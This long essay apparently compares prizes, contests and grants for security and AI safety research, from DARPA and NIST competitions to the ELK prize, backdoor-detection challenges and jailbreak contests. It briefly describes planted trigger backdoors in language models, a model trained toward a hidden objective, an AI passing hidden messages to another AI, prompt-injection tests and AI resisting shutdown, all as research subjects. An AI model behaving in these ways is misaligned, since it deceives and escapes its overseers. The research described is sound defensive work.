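The systems had to run for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to whether the systems kept working. Trail of Bits and Theori were doing well until around the time they had to analyse Wireshark, a large program whose test files took up roughly a terabyte. Both systems probably ran out of disk space. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory, and the team scored almost nothing. A reliable system that used only standard techniques could have finished in the top three.

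This test makes sense for a sponsor who wants tools that work, but it is less helpful for one who wants new ideas, because a team with a brilliant method scores badly if its disk fills up. Such a contest may also draw researchers into weeks of engineering that they can't publish. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, said on DARPA's podcast that his team was still correcting a serious mistake six hours before the deadline.

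Some of the published lessons concern fairness. In the semifinal, a team good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them had little chance, because it had to find each flaw before it could get credit for repairing it. In the final, the organisers judged repairs using evidence from every team. They also replaced the different technical set-ups for each piece of software with a standard one from Google, which saved everyone a lot of work.

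The organisers recorded enough to score the systems but too little to explain why the systems failed, so Zhang and colleagues often had to guess the causes. They recommend that future organisers keep fuller records and enter a simple system of their own for comparison. They also suggest adding one track for entrants with small computing budgets and another for openly available AI models. Two teams had customised such models, but only one used them in the final, because commercial models were less risky. Zhang and colleagues also warn of burnout, because teams worked for two years while the rules and the AI models kept changing.

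The study is unusually thorough, but many of its authors competed in the contest, including members of the winning team, and others helped organise it, so they may have been inclined to see the contest as worthwhile.

### Who stayed with the subject

DARPA ran no contest of this kind for seven years after 2016, so the second contest, AIxCC, gives a rough idea of who had stayed in the field. Of the seven small businesses that won $1 million in 2024, four had taken part in the Cyber Grand Challenge: Shellphish, Trail of Bits, SIFT and GrammaTech. Tyler Nighswander of Theori had been on the winning team in 2016. At least four of the seven AIxCC finalists had some connection with the earlier contest.

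This continuity is impressive for a field in which students graduate and companies change direction, but some of these people would probably have stayed anyway. SIFT had started its work on automatic repair without the contest. Its researchers published a paper on their repair system, FUZZBUSTER, in 2013, the year before teams registered for the first contest. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper when describing Lacrosse's system more than a decade later. There is also no similar record of the many teams that registered in 2014 and never reached the final, or of comparable researchers who did not enter.

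The test material also lasted. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* keeps the results of the 2016 final online, and researchers have used the contest's programs to compare methods of finding flaws, which helps people who never competed.

There is better evidence that the second contest changed how people worked. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible, said that competitors had expected traditional program analysis to win and came to see how much AI added. That is a change of method within one subject, much like the spread of neural networks after ImageNet. The competitors could have learned this from the new AI models without a contest, although perhaps a little later. Some needed no persuading, such as Michael Brown of Trail of Bits, who had worked on AI for security for about seven years.

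It is too early to say whether the finalists will stay this time. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million for teams that use their tools in software for critical infrastructure. Each team can earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000. All seven had to release their systems for anyone to use before they could collect their main prizes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, Brown said Trail of Bits would reinvest much of its $3 million, partly in maintaining its tool. The company has also released a version that runs on a laptop. The systems in the final needed large cloud accounts, which few volunteer developers could afford.

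The contest seems to have led to new collaborations too. Members of three rival teams wrote the main study together, with help from the other four teams. DARPA's 2005 contest for driverless vehicles seems to have had a similar effect.

### Encryption standards and no prize money

NIST's competitions attract years of work without offering a cash prize. The agency sets encryption standards for the US government, and companies around the world build the same algorithms into phones, browsers and payment systems. When NIST needs a new standard, it invites cryptographers to propose one. It publishes the proposals, and anyone may try to break them over the several years in which NIST narrows the list.

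| Purpose | Entries due | Submissions | Accepted for review | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General encryption (AES) | 1998 | 21 | 15 | Rijndael, 2000 |
| Digital fingerprints of files (SHA-3) | 2008 | 64 | 51 | Keccak, 2012 |
| Protection against quantum computers | 2017 | 82 | 69 | Four algorithms in 2022, a fifth in 2025 |
| Small devices such as sensors | 2019 | 57 | 56 | Ascon, 2023 |

NIST offered no cash prize in any of these competitions, and entrants for AES had to agree that anyone could use the winning design without paying them. They also had to supply a full specification, working code and an analysis of the design's security. But for a cryptographer, few achievements compare with designing an algorithm that runs on billions of devices. Losing wastes less work than in most contests because entrants can publish their designs, and other researchers can publish attacks on them.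 Joan Daemen, one of the two Belgians who designed Rijndael, later won again as part of the Keccak team.

NIST's deadlines probably affected what cryptographers worked on, since a design for a standard has to meet that standard's requirements. But the agency usually acts when a subject is already attracting attention. It began the SHA-3 competition after researchers found serious weaknesses in older algorithms, and the post-quantum one after years of warnings that a large quantum computer could break the encryption in common use. Many entrants would have worked on these problems in some form without a competition, but nobody can tell how many from the number of submissions.

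In 2021 Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version of SIKE, an entry its researchers had helped to design as a defence against quantum computers. The following year two mathematicians in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke that version in minutes and a full-sized one in about an hour, on an ordinary computer. They used a theorem from 1997 that few people in cryptography knew. The money may have encouraged them, but SIKE had also just advanced to another round of NIST's review, and breaking it would have made them well known even without a prize.

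A small foundation cannot copy the main attraction of NIST's competitions, which is that US agencies have to follow NIST's encryption standards and most of the world's software companies choose to. A foundation that declared its own standard for testing AI models would have to persuade a large developer to adopt it, and researchers would want the developer's promise before spending two years on an entry.

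### The Internet Defense Prize

Facebook started the Internet Defense Prize in 2014 with USENIX, an association that runs one of the leading academic conferences on computer security. The first prize, $50,000, went to Johannes Dahse and Thorsten Holz of Ruhr University Bochum for a way to find website flaws that let an attacker store harmful data that does damage later. The award then rose to $100,000. In 2015 it went to a Georgia Tech group for a way to detect a dangerous kind of memory error, and in 2016 to the designers of an encryption method that resists quantum computers. The 2017 winners had developed a way to spot emails that trick employees into giving away passwords.

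All four winning entries were papers that the conference had already accepted. Dahse and Holz could hardly have chosen their subject to win the prize, because it did not exist when they began. Later entrants could have planned for it, but the conference accepted about 70 papers a year, so a $100,000 prize was worth roughly $1,400 per accepted paper. That might persuade someone with a finished paper to send it to USENIX instead of a rival conference, but it is a weak reason to start a year's research on a new subject.

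The prize could still affect what winners did next, and Facebook hoped that they would use the money to turn their research into working defences. Taesoo Kim, one of the 2015 winners, led Team Atlanta to victory ten years later. Two of the 2016 winners, Léo Ducas and Peter Schwabe, helped to design one of the algorithms that NIST chose in 2022. These successes don't show that the prize helped, because a jury that picks the best papers at a leading conference will often pick people who go on to do well. Kim was also already working on software flaws when he won, and Ducas and Schwabe on defences against quantum computers.

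### What a sponsor with $50,000 could copy

The Internet Defense Prize is the easiest of these competitions to copy but probably the least likely to change what anyone researches. A small sponsor would do better to borrow from DARPA's contests without offering the large prizes. The feature most worth copying is a ready-made test, because it saves newcomers weeks of preparation and remains useful after the contest. DARPA built much of its own test material, with help from more than 100 organisations in the second contest. A sponsor with $50,000 would have to adapt an existing test and attach the contest to an existing conference, as the Trojan Detection Challenge did for AI safety.

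Before announcing a prize, the sponsor should find out whether an ordinary AI tool can already do the task. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the 63 planted flaws from AIxCC and the evidence needed to locate each one. It repaired 33 of them correctly, for about $120 in model fees and a week of an expert's time. The expert was needed because 20 of the 53 repairs that passed the automatic tests were wrong. A sponsor who skipped this step could pay $50,000 for repairs that an existing tool can make for about $120 in model fees, or give the prize to an entry that only appeared to work.

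The money could then go out in stages, as DARPA's did. Suppose the sponsor wants researchers from other fields to work on detecting backdoors in AI models. It could divide the $50,000 like this:

- $5,000 to adapt a test and try existing tools on it
- $15,000 to give five teams $3,000 each, on the basis of a short plan
- $10,000 for computing, unless a company donates it
- $10,000 in prizes
- $10,000 for entrants who get their method into regular use at an AI developer or in a public testing tool

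The sponsor could reserve the five advance payments for people who had never published on the subject. DARPA's judges chose businesses that looked likely to succeed, and several were already in the field. A sponsor that did the same would mostly pay for existing work. The payment of $3,000 covers about three weeks of a doctoral student's time at MIT's stipend, which might be enough to learn the test and make a first attempt, but not to change fields. Other teams should still be able to enter without the payment, since Team Atlanta won AIxCC without one.

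This budget includes nothing for administration or publicity, which can cost far more than the prizes, so the plan depends on a conference that already has organisers and on judges who work for free. Winners could also lose interest once they are paid. Holding back the last $10,000 gives them some reason to continue, and DARPA likewise pays its finalists in $10,000 steps for putting their tools to use. A promise from an AI developer to try the best method on its own models would cost the sponsor nothing and might attract more good researchers than another $10,000 in prizes.

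## Small prizes for AI safety research

Funders have offered prizes for AI safety research since at least 2017, often in amounts that a small foundation could afford. Several organisers announced their results on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, and people replied there with their reasons for entering or not entering. None of these prizes included a comparison group, so the evidence is mostly what people said at the time and what they did afterwards.

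### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev invited people to publish new ideas about AI alignment, with prize money from the researcher Paul Christiano. A blog post could win as easily as a long paper. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported in *Announcement* that they received more than 40 entries, "much more than we dared to hope for", and paid $15,000 instead of the promised $5,000. They then held three more rounds.

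| Round | Open for | Entries | Entries a week | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (to December 2017) | 8 weeks | About 40 | 4.8 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 (to April 2018) | 11 weeks | 37 | 3.4 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 (to June 2018) | 11 weeks | 12 | 1.1 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 (to December 2018) | 24 weeks | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The entry counts come from LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. It gives the total paid as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

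Entries fell by three-quarters while the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. This is weaker evidence that money did not matter than it appears, because entrants could not know these averages in advance. They knew only the minimum purse, which was $10,000 in both the second and third rounds, and had to guess the number of entries. Someone who expected 40 entries in the third round would have expected an average of $250, but the actual average was $833. One reader argued that the decline should correct itself, since fewer entries give each entrant a better chance of winning. That might have happened if the organisers had published a running count of entries.

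### Why the entries fell

The organisers ended the prize in January 2019 because participation had slowed from round to round. Slepnev said he had suggested stopping. He still thought the prize was a good use of money, and they could have found more, but it took up their time and he did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

He thought novelty had attracted many of the early entrants. He also doubted that anyone would do good AI safety work "just for a chance at 5K dollars", and thought prestige was the stronger incentive. Prestige depends partly on how many people take part, so each fall in entries could lead to another. He expected a prize ten times larger to attract mostly bad entries.

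Entrants put more weight on discouragement. One guessed that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on, then given up when they saw how polished the winning work was. This person had felt the same discouragement in the second round. Another reader suspected that amateurs disliked competing with professionals who were already paid a salary for the same work.

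The timing of the decline fits discouragement slightly better than fading novelty. If novelty had been the main attraction, entries should have dropped most after the first round, but the second round received almost as many as the first. Entries fell sharply in the third round, after potential entrants had seen established researchers dominate two lists of winners. But the same pattern would appear if people had used the first two rounds to finish ideas they already had and then run out. The organisers could have distinguished these explanations by asking people why they had stopped entering, and one entrant suggested a survey. Mowshowitz promised to report what he had learned, but readers were still asking for the report months later.

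### Money for people already in the field

In the first round, four of the six winners worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or the Foundational Research Institute, two organisations that studied risks from advanced AI. These four received $11,000 of the $15,000 awarded. In the second round, all but $1,000 went to researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Australian National University and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Over the four rounds, three MIRI researchers won $28,000 between them, nearly half of the total. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists some of the first winning posts among its research updates.

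The first prize in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper. A reader of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's second-round *Announcement* (2018) asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should reward a paper that had clearly been under way already. Christiano replied that he wanted people who do good alignment research to have plenty of money. Paying only for additional work, he argued, would save him some money at the researchers' expense, and every winner would have to pretend that they might not have done the work without the prize.

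This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to reward a whole field. It also means that the prize was partly a recognition prize, so a low share of additional work does not make it a failure by Christiano's standard. Another reader still considered it a failure, because they thought that by the later rounds the winners were mostly people who would have done the work anyway and had stopped thinking about the prize.

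When the prize ended, a member of LessWrong's staff looked through the winners and found none whose full-time project was something other than alignment. Alexander Turner, who won money in the last two rounds, corrected him. During the third round, Turner had been taking courses and researching molecule design, and had worked on alignment in his spare time for five to ten hours a week.

Turner is the prize's closest match to the redirected professor in the backdoor example, but he had other reasons to change subject. He developed his first idea as part of an internship application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, then extended it for a statistics project. He had already interned at CHAI when he won a first prize in the fourth round (CHAI, 2019). Two years later he was still working on alignment and studying why AI systems might seek power.

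The other winners mostly stayed in the field they were already in. Of the fourteen people who won or shared an award, at least ten had worked on alignment or closely related questions before their first win, and at least ten, largely the same people, were doing so two years afterwards. Vanessa Kosoy, for example, was at MIRI when she won in 2018. Years later, Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* described her as an independent researcher, supported by MIRI and pursuing the same agenda.

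### Work that the prize did bring about

Several people nevertheless said the prize had changed what they did. Kosoy thought that without it she probably would have written her winning essay much later or not at all. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but the prize gave her a reason to explain the research programme behind them. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the essay first prize in the third round partly because it was much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject.

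Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a post classifying the ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it. He had left the post one-fifth written in a drafts folder for months, and said he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He also said that finishing it had started him writing in public. Another researcher, David Manheim, soon worked with him to turn the classification into a paper.

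The prize led both researchers to finish and publish something other people could use, but it did not bring them into the field, since they were already paid to think about alignment. This is probably the easiest kind of additional work for a small prize to buy. Garrabrant's gratitude for winning may have influenced his account of an abandoned draft, but the account is specific enough to be believable.

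People who won nothing also reported some effects. One reader said the prize had spurred them to put real effort into alignment. They were confident that this was "not about the money" and guessed that it was because the prize showed that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs. Another was already reading about the philosophy of reference and planned to hurry a little to enter the second round, but the reading led nowhere and they had nothing to submit. But one reader who had considered writing more to compete for the money did no extra work in the end.

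Everitt said that recognition meant more to him than the cash, and a first-round winner found thoughtful comments almost more rewarding than money. Slepnev had emailed feedback to entrants, including some who lost. A sponsor could offer such feedback without raising the prize money, although writing 40 sets of comments would take its judges a good deal of time.

### Is a year long enough?

One defender of the prize thought the critics had given up too early. The defender argued that if a few people produce most of the valuable research, the early money will naturally go to established researchers. Its purpose is to convince other talented people that more prizes will follow, so that they spend the time needed to become competitive. It could easily take more than a year for new winners to appear. The defender recommended that sponsors commit in advance to keep awarding prizes for a substantial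 time, because people plan differently if they trust that an idea that takes six months to develop will still be rewarded.

Two readers seem to have been making plans of this kind. One had missed the fourth deadline and was preparing for a fifth round. The other, a doctoral student, had hoped to enter after making more progress on their research. The prize lasted 14 months, less time than many students need to choose a thesis topic, so it cannot show what a permanent prize would do.

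Still, a longer prize might not have worked. The defender's theory predicts that participation will grow as people come to trust the offer, but participation shrank each time the organisers kept their promise. To test the theory at the fourth round's rate of $20,000 per half-year, a funder would have to commit $200,000 over five years. After the discussion, Slepnev decided that beginners need small, gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes contest, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. Other readers warned that money would not produce many more mentors, because most people qualified to mentor were already doing it or were too busy with research.

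### The diamond in the vault

Christiano tried again in 2022 with a much more specific question, which was how to get an AI system to report what it knows. He had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then had two researchers, and it held a contest on this problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the AI may be able to tell even though the people watching cannot.

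If people train the AI to answer questions by rewarding answers they can confirm, it could learn to tell the truth, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both strategies earn the same reward when the camera is working, and they differ only when it shows something false. Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour telling the truth. ARC then tried to think of a case in which the proposal would fail.

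ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a proposal that survived the counterexamples ARC already knew, and a proposal that took a new idea to defeat could win $50,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reported that ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave $1,000 each to 24 honourable mentions. The total was $274,000, or about $1,390 per proposal received. More than a quarter of the proposals won money.

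That was 18 times what the AI Alignment Prize paid in its first round, for about five times as many entries. The square-root rule from the lottery model predicts slightly more than four times as many. The match is partly luck, because the field had grown since 2017 and ARC had set no limit on the number of prizes. But the result fits the general pattern that entries rise much more slowly than prize money.

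Of the 28 people and teams on ARC's list of the main approaches, 16 suggested versions of the same idea, which was to train the AI to give answers useful to a second AI. ARC replied that the first AI could pass hidden messages to the second, for example through its choice of words or by making up answers to questions that no human could check. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how similar they would be. Economists expect this kind of duplicated effort in an open contest. ARC might have reduced it by publishing each proposal as it came in, but it released its summaries only after the deadline.

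One winner of an earlier ELK award found a way to share credit anyway. David Dalrymple estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without a comment by another entrant, Scott Viteri. He used the Shapley value, a formula that pays people their average contribution over every order in which they could have joined a project. If the idea is worth 1, Dalrymple alone would have produced ½ on average and Viteri's comment alone nothing. Viteri therefore adds nothing if he comes first and ½ if he comes second, and his share is

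(0 + ½)/2 = ¼.

Dalrymple wrote in a comment on ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) that he had suggested ARC give Viteri a quarter of the award, and that he believed it had done so. Viteri later won $10,000 for his own proposal.

### A contest as a job interview

ARC held the ELK contest mostly to find people it might hire, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). Karnofsky was on ARC's board, so he was ineligible for the $15,000 that his own proposals would have earned. He said ARC feared that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

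For this purpose, a proposal that ARC had already thought of was still useful because it showed that the entrant could reach the same point alone. The contest also led one unsuccessful entrant to learn some basics of machine learning, despite spending a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends. On LessWrong's page for *Prizes for ELK proposals*, someone who had joined the site about a month earlier was flattered to receive an award and wrote that it "makes me want to try harder at ELK". Another reader hesitated to start because ARC had said that it might close the contest early. ARC could have avoided this by fixing the deadline at the start.

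Some of the winners' careers are easy to trace.

| Winner | At the time of the contest | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | Doctoral student in mathematics | Studying how language models represent truth |
| Adam Jermyn | Astrophysicist | Interpretability researcher at Anthropic |
| Nicholas Schiefer | Doctoral student in theoretical computer science | AI safety researcher at Anthropic |
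| Oam Patel | Undergraduate | Co-author of a method for making language models more truthful |
| Jacob Hilton | Alignment researcher at OpenAI | Researcher at ARC |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Doctoral student in AI safety | The same |
| Victoria Krakovna | Safety researcher at DeepMind | The same |

The moves in the table's first four rows look much more like lasting redirection than anything that followed the AI Alignment Prize. If the contest had caused those four moves and nothing else, each would have cost $68,500, a little over half the yearly cost of a doctoral student in MIT's computer science department. But people who became well-known AI safety researchers are easier to trace than people who returned to physics or mathematics, so the table makes the contest look better than it was. All four had also chosen to spend weeks on an obscure alignment problem, and the field was offering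 newcomers plenty of jobs, courses and grants in 2022, so they might have moved without the contest. ARC could at least find out whether winning mattered by comparing entrants who narrowly won $5,000 with those who narrowly missed it.

None of the proposals solved the problem. ARC moved on to a mathematical question about when it is reasonable to assume two quantities are independent, which it regarded as central to its approach. The puzzle became less hypothetical as models improved. In 2025 Marks led a study at Anthropic in which four teams of researchers investigated a language model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the teams discovered the objective.

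### Essays that change a judge's mind

ARC's judges had a list of counterexamples to work from, but other sponsors have asked for arguments and relied on experts to choose the best. The AI Alignment Awards, announced in November 2022, offered up to $100,000 for ideas on how to stop an AI system from learning the wrong goal when several goals fit its training equally well, or on how to build a system that does not resist being switched off. Orpheus16 and Olive Branch (2023), writing under their LessWrong usernames, announced the results the following July in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. A reader's first response was to translate the main point of a winning entry into standard technical language, which suggests that one difficulty in judging such work is having to work out whether an idea is new before deciding whether it is good.

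Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, also in 2023, paid first prizes of $50,000 and second prizes of $37,500 for essays that might change the grantmaker's opinions about AI. At least two of the winning essays were already online when the contest opened in March, although Open Philanthropy had said the previous November that a contest was coming. It also gave a special prize of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and experts debated the risk of human extinction. A few months earlier, it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. The prize may have drawn more attention to the tournament, but it can hardly have affected whether the tournament took place.

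Good judges are also hard to keep. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, one judge apologised for commenting on only some of the winning essays. Another, Wei Dai, had withdrawn from the formal judging because of timing problems.

### Tasks that larger models get wrong

In June 2022 a group of researchers announced the Inverse Scaling Prize, offering up to $250,000 for tasks at which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Language models usually do better at a task as they get larger, and the researchers wanted exceptions because these might reveal faults that would grow as AI advanced. Entrants submitted a set of questions, and the organisers measured how models of many sizes performed on it. Reviewers then judged whether the result mattered. The top prize was $100,000, with smaller ones of $20,000 and $5,000.

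The organisers received more than 80 entries over two rounds and awarded eleven prizes of $5,000. They decided that no entry deserved more, so they paid out $55,000 and kept the remaining $195,000. A sponsor with a fixed standard can withhold prize money in this way, but entrants who were attracted by the $100,000 were then competing for much less than they thought.

In one winning task, called Hindsight Neglect, models had to judge whether bets had been a good idea. In the examples they were given first, good bets had won and bad bets had lost. The test then used a sensible bet that happened to lose. Larger models were more likely to label it a mistake, apparently because they had learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes.

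Google researchers soon tested the eleven tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still fell with model size on only four of them. On six others, it fell at first and then recovered in the largest model. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect. Much of what the contest found was therefore a temporary weakness of the models available in 2022. Researchers could discover this because the contest had given them a set of tasks to test later models on, at the low cost of $5,000 for each winning task.

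People who had not entered the Inverse Scaling Prize also studied its subject. At a weekend event run by Apart Research in December 2022, 34 participants produced eleven projects, including work on latent knowledge, backdoors and three possible cases of inverse scaling, one of which was partly convincing. The prize had closed by then, so the money could not have been the attraction, and a well-defined question seems to have been enough to prompt a weekend's work.

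### Fifty thousand dollars to find a backdoor

The Trojan Detection Challenge resembled the backdoor contest a foundation might design. In 2022, researchers connected with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco organisation, offered $50,000 in prizes at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They trained many small image-recognition networks and planted a backdoor, or "trojan", in some of them. Contestants wrote programs to pick out the altered networks or identify the trigger that activated the backdoor. In another part of the contest, they tried to build backdoors that were harder to detect. CAIS has also modelled how much its contests cost relative to the research they produce.

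The organisers moved on to language models in 2023, with $30,000 in prizes. They planted many triggers, each of which made a model produce a particular harmful sentence, then gave contestants the sentences and asked them to find the triggers. A 2024 paper by some of the contestants, led by Narek Maloyan, reported that the best methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers by the contest's measure. Guessing sentences similar to the published examples did about as well.

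Contestants could easily find text that made the model produce the harmful sentence, but it was usually different from the text the organisers had planted. If the organisers had only checked whether the model misbehaved, they would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. They learned that it wasn't by also measuring whether contestants had found the planted text. In the other half of the contest, people looked for prompts that made a model misbehave. That half had a more practical successor in HarmBench, a standard test for comparing such attacks that several of the organisers published in 2024.

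In 2026 Delaney described a similar puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who offered $50,000 to people who could work out the hidden trigger in a language model. Anybody could download the model and inspect its internal workings. Delaney counts this as a prize for interpretability, the study of how a network produces its answers, and thinks its subject was fun enough to attract publicity.

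He is more cautious about interpretability prizes that specify a method. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler pieces, were very popular and then lost favour. A prize for better ones would have kept people working on them just as others were leaving. The Jane Street puzzle avoids this problem because contestants can use any method that finds the trigger.

### Paying people to build the tests

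SafeBench, which CAIS launched in March 2024, offered $250,000 for new ways to measure the safety of AI systems. In 2025 its judges gave three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. One first prize went to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks from professional competitions. Another went to AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can take over an AI assistant by hiding instructions in the emails and web pages it reads. The third went to BackdoorLLM, a collection of backdoor attacks on language models.

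Others soon used some of the winning tests. By January 2025, before CAIS had announced the winners, the US government's AI Safety Institute had used AgentDojo in its research on hijacking AI assistants. Developers also adopted Cybench. When it came out in 2024, the best model solved less than a fifth of the tasks without help. By early 2026, Anthropic's strongest model could solve nearly all of the tasks the company ran, and Anthropic could no longer learn much from the score.

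The prize probably deserves only a little of the credit. All three first-prize tests were public by the end of August 2024, six months before the deadline. JailBreakV, which won a second prize, appeared within about two weeks of SafeBench's launch, so its creators must have done almost all the work before they could have heard of the competition. For a university group, a test that AI developers adopt is a valuable publication even without a prize. The prize may have encouraged some of the later entries, or led their creators to make the tests easier to use.

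### Large crowds of attackers

In some recent contests, participants have tried to break the safeguards on AI models. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new system for blocking questions about chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight of its test questions, and $20,000 for a single method that worked on all of them. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four succeeded, and Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that all the participants spent.

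That spring the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute ran a larger contest, where people attacked 22 AI models acting as assistants with access to tools such as email. The contest offered about $170,000 in prizes and drew 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which made a model break its rules. The sponsors paid less than $3 per successful attack and used the strongest attacks to build a test for later models.

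OpenAI added judges to this format. In August 2025 it offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download. It asked for findings that others could reproduce, and people from leading AI companies helped judge them. Durner, an entrant, reported that the contest drew more than 600 submissions despite slim odds of winning, so the offer came to about $830 per submission. Fifteen teams later presented their work.

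These contests show that prizes can quickly attract a lot of work to a task that people can start right away. The contests resemble bug bounties, and many of the contestants may have already enjoyed attacking AI models. As with Google's bug hunters, the prizes may mostly have changed which models they attacked.

### Opinion or a score

The table compares the prizes for which both the money and the number of entries are known. The last column gives the money per entry, which does not measure how much of the work happened because of the prizes.

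| Prize | How the sponsor chose winners | Money | Entries | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | Organisers' opinion | $60,000 | About 99 | $610 |
| ELK prize, 2022 | Experts looking for counterexamples | $274,000 | 197 | $1,390 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Measured result, then reviewers | $55,000 | More than 80 | Less than $690 |
| Anthropic's safeguard challenge, 2025 | Fixed set of questions | $55,000 | 339 people | $160 |
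| OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge, 2025 | Judges, with reproducible evidence | $500,000 (offered) | More than 600 | Up to $830 |

A score makes it easier for outsiders to compete. Someone can find the trigger in Jane Street's model without knowing what alignment researchers find interesting or how they write. That knowledge mattered a lot in the AI Alignment Prize, and most of the money went to people who had it. Contestants can also check their own progress against a test, whereas some ELK entrants found out that their idea was old only when ARC replied.

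Even so, the clearest cases of people entering AI safety followed ELK, which had no automatic test. Entrants had to understand a research problem well enough to propose an answer, and some went on to work on related problems. Someone who tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules learns much less about why the safeguards failed. Automatically scored contests are therefore more useful for getting a lot of work done, while judged contests may be better for finding potential researchers, provided the sponsor has time to read the entries and something to offer the entrants next.

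Judges also make more mistakes. ARC acknowledged that its standards had differed between the two halves of the contest, and it did not have time to correct its errors, so its $274,000 bought only a rough ranking of the entries. It told entrants not to treat the lack of a prize as a reliable sign that their idea was bad.

A sponsor could reduce the guesswork by waiting. In a comment below Delaney's essay, a reader suggests a "rolling hindsight" prize in which a new jury decides each year who most improved the prospects for AI in each of several earlier years. Judging each of ten years of work once a year for the following ten years would require 100 awards, which would cost $1 billion at $10 million each. A foundation with $50,000 could afford only $500 per award, too little to justify calling a jury. It could instead pay $25,000 when the contest closes and, two years later, pay the other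 $25,000 to the entrants whose work other researchers had used most. In SafeBench, a delay would have helped the judges distinguish the tests that developers adopted from those that merely looked useful, though it would not have shown whether anyone built them because of the prize.

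## Grants and contracts for AI safety, and how their costs compare with prizes

In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, began offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million for alignment research. The fund, called the Alignment Project, started with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, and had £27 million by February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

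If the whole £27 million goes to those 60 projects, each gets £450,000 on average. That is about $600,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million ($7.5 million). This amount would fund a typical computing project at NSF's rates for two and a half to four years.

Losing applicants spent much less time than the losers of a research contest do. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first form to about 1,200 words on the problem, timetable and budget. Only shortlisted applicants wrote a full proposal, and each had four weeks to do it with help from an expert. If the first form took two days and the full proposal another ten, the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants spent about eight working years in total. If each had instead spent three months on a losing contest entry, the total would have been 185 years, although that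 work would have produced some research.

The Alignment Project also differs from an ordinary grant because AISI pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. The university or company therefore has to cover each month's costs first, but unlike a prize entrant, it doesn't have to win to get the money back. The milestones give AISI some of the control that a research contract would, and they may make it harder for researchers to follow an unexpected result.

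### How many grantees were new to alignment

AISI wanted newcomers to apply. Its guidance welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, and *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a series of posts on LessWrong, said the fund had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers underrate. But AISI also scored teams on their expertise and track record, and asked for up to five pieces of relevant earlier work.

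Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 60 projects went to newcomers. The table lists eight projects that AISI or the grantees' institutions have described, along with what the researchers were best known for beforehand.

| Researchers | Project | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | AI safety |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Whether models know when someone is testing them | AI security and safety |
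| Ben Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems | Machine learning, including learning from human preferences |
| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | What data AI systems need to reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics and optimisation |
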